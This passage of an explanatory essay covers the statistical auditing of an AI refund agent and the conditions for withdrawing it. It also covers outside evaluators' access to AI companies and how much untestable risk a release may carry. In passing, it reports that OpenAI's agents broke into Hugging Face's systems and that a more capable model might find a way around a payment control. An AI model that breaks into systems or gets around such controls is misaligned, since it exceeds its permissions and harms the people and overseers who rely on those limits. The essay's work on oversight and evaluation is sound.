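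A *sequential test* controls this error however often anyone looks. The shop begins with a score of 1 and updates it after each audited request. A violation multiplies the score by 3, and a correct decision multiplies it by 0.997/0.999, or about 0.998. After n requests with k violations, the score is

E = 3ᵏ × (0.997/0.999)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

These factors compare two hypotheses. A violation is three times as likely if R1's rate is 3 in 1,000 as it is at the limit of 1 in 1,000, and a correct decision is slightly less likely. If the chance of a violation on each audited request is 1 in 1,000, the score stays the same on average:

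0.001 × 3 + 0.999 × (0.997/0.999) = 1

If the rate is lower, the score tends to shrink. The score behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever holding $100, because otherwise she would average more than the $1 she started with. So the shop can check the score every evening and withdraw Claim 2 if the score ever reaches 100, with at most a 1% risk of withdrawing a true claim.

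With 14 violations in 5,000 requests, the score is about 219, which is above the threshold of 100. With 13, it would be about 73, which is too low. Being free to look at any time weakens the guarantee, because a score of 219 corresponds to an error probability of at most 1 in 219, compared with 1 in 1,400 for the single look. If R1's true rate is 3 in 1,000, the score typically reaches 100 after about 3,500 audited requests, or three weeks at this shop.

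A long run of clean requests also makes the score slow to react to new violations. After 5,000 clean requests it is about 0.00004, and R1 would need about nine violations in quick succession to bring it back to 1. If the agent got worse after a good year, the shop might not notice for a long time. The shop should therefore restart the score at 1 every month. That raises the risk of a false withdrawal to about 11% a year, which a shop may accept if a false alarm means only a few days of checking. It has to choose the factor of 3, the threshold and the restart dates before the audit begins.

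### Changes that void the evidence

Evidence about R1 is valid only while its operating conditions remain essentially the same. Pan and colleagues want engineers to document every change to a prompt, policy, model, tool or workflow, and to retest whatever it affects. For the shop, the effects differ by claim:

- **A new model** removes the support for Claims 2, 3 and 4. The proof of Claim 1 survives, but an engineer should repeat the attempts to get around the payment service, since a more capable model may find a route that the old one missed.
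- **A new tool** can undo Claim 1. If R1 can issue store credit, it has a way to give away $900 without the payment service.
- **New instructions** also remove the support for Claims 2, 3 and 4, even if the change is a single sentence.
- **New users** can void all four. British customers bring amounts in pounds, which affects a premise of the proof as well as the random sample.

The shop's hashes don't reveal a change inside a vendor's model, so the shop could rerun the same 200 requests every night and look for a jump in how often R1 pays, refuses or asks staff. It can notice new kinds of users from weekly counts of currencies, languages and order types. If an agent updates itself, Pan and colleagues would treat every update it keeps as a repair that creates a new version.

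When the evidence for a claim expires, the claim becomes undecided, not refuted. After a change to its instructions, R1 may be as good as it was before, but nobody has shown that yet.

For either outcome, the approval memo needs a list of conditions for withdrawal, with an action and a responsible person for each. One confirmed unapproved payment ends Claim 1, a score of 100 ends Claim 2, and a mismatched hash suspends every claim that depended on the old version. The engineers still have five working days to show that a grader or log was at fault, but at 280 violations a month, R1 would make about 65 more in that week. R1 should therefore send the affected kinds of request to staff while the engineers investigate. If nobody can tell which kinds are affected, it should send every request to staff.

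### Who judges

The engineers who built R1 want to see it in service, and the managers who approved it would have to admit a mistake to withdraw it. The shop should therefore let someone else, such as the compliance officer, draw the audit sample and switch R1 off without their approval. An outsider would be even better, if she has enough access.

AI companies have begun to let outsiders in. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access, of which METR has the highest. SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological risks, is in the lowest. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, a nonprofit research lab. Transluce's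 *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describe their own arrangements. The most detailed terms are these:

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, except customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Anthropic can't veto findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public |
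| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six staff for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavorable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected alignment tests and many transcripts | Controls its own report, but OpenAI may request redactions, and results on internal-only models stay private |

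METR's first task at OpenAI covers misbehavior in a single training run, the company's largest so far to use reinforcement learning. Goodfire will analyze models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two seem allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people it has not approved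 in advance. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), Apollo's head of research said in early December that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering one part of one model's training. If so, Apollo may be unable to settle its four claims for OpenAI's models in general.

The criticism of OpenAI's terms is fair given Altman's promise, but the terms are still an improvement on earlier practice. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. Apollo and Transluce can now at least state publicly what they could not examine.

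### What outsiders need in order to refute a claim

Suppose an outside assessor learns only that staff found 14 violations by R1. If staff audited 5,000 requests, Claim 2 is false, but if they audited 50,000, the claim allows up to 50 violations and 14 is strong evidence in its favor. The assessor can't tell which without the number of requests audited. For the same reason, Pan and colleagues use incident reports that lack a denominator only to classify causes, not to calculate rates.

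The assessor also needs the version, or the shop can reply that the violations came from an agent it has already replaced. She needs the logs so that she doesn't have to accept the shop's own grading. She should draw the sample herself, because the calculation that gave 0.0007 doesn't apply to 5,000 requests chosen by the shop. But one payment record, the approval log and a hash are enough to refute Claim 1, without any denominator. For Claim 3, she has to be able to run R1 herself, several times on each request.

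Outside evaluators need enough time to use the access they get. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, write that these evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The three outside researchers who investigated had six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they described as significantly worse than that of human researchers. (The magazine's parent organization has sued OpenAI.) The researchers had the logs, but the error rate of the agents analyzing them was unknown.

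METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so although METR could judge the claim, its readers have to trust METR. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defended them on the grounds that the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. Redactions matter less when they leave out only minor details. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, METR stated that, except where noted, the redactions had removed nothing important to its conclusions.

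McCandlish's reason may hold for the details of a training method, but it is much weaker for counts. A shop can publish "14 violations in 5,000 randomly chosen requests, version R1, staff grading" without revealing anything about a customer or its software, and a stranger can check the calculation from that line alone.

Payment is another possible source of bias. Transluce takes no money from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Anthropic holds that evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate, but its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also says that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation.

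### How much untestable risk a release may carry

Even if Claim 2 is well supported, there could still be almost 100 violations a month, and no practical test can rule out a fault that appears once in 10 million requests. People disagree about how to handle the remaining risk.

The strict position is that a developer who can't show that a serious failure is rare enough should not release the system, even if the verdict is "undecided". Butler and Finelli calculate that showing a failure probability of one in a billion would take longer than anyone can test, which supports this position. Ladkin and Littlewood add that statistical evidence is rarely sufficient by itself, and that knowledge of a program's internal workings is rarely if ever sufficient either.

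Others reply that every release carries unmeasured risks, and so does keeping the current arrangement. The shop's staff also break the refund policy, perhaps more often than R1, and nobody required 2,995 clean decisions from them before they started work. The assessors at the Sizewell B nuclear plant were similarly practical when they accepted a weaker figure for its software than originally required.

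Much of the disagreement depends on whether something outside the agent limits the damage. R1 decides about 3,300 requests a day and can pay at most $200 on each order without approval, so it could lose at most about $670,000 in a day. If the payment service also stops at a daily total of $200,000, R1 can lose no more than that in a day, whatever unknown faults it has. The managers can then decide, without knowing how likely such a day is, whether the shop could survive it. When the loss is limited like this, a small release with close auditing is a reasonable way to settle an undecided claim.

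The developers of the most capable models can't set such a ceiling on the harms that worry people most. METR and Anthropic agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR writes that much of the redacted evidence in its October assessment had several plausible interpretations. In September, Amodei called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. The strict position is better when a harm is unlimited and irreversible, because an audit after release can't undo the failures it detects.
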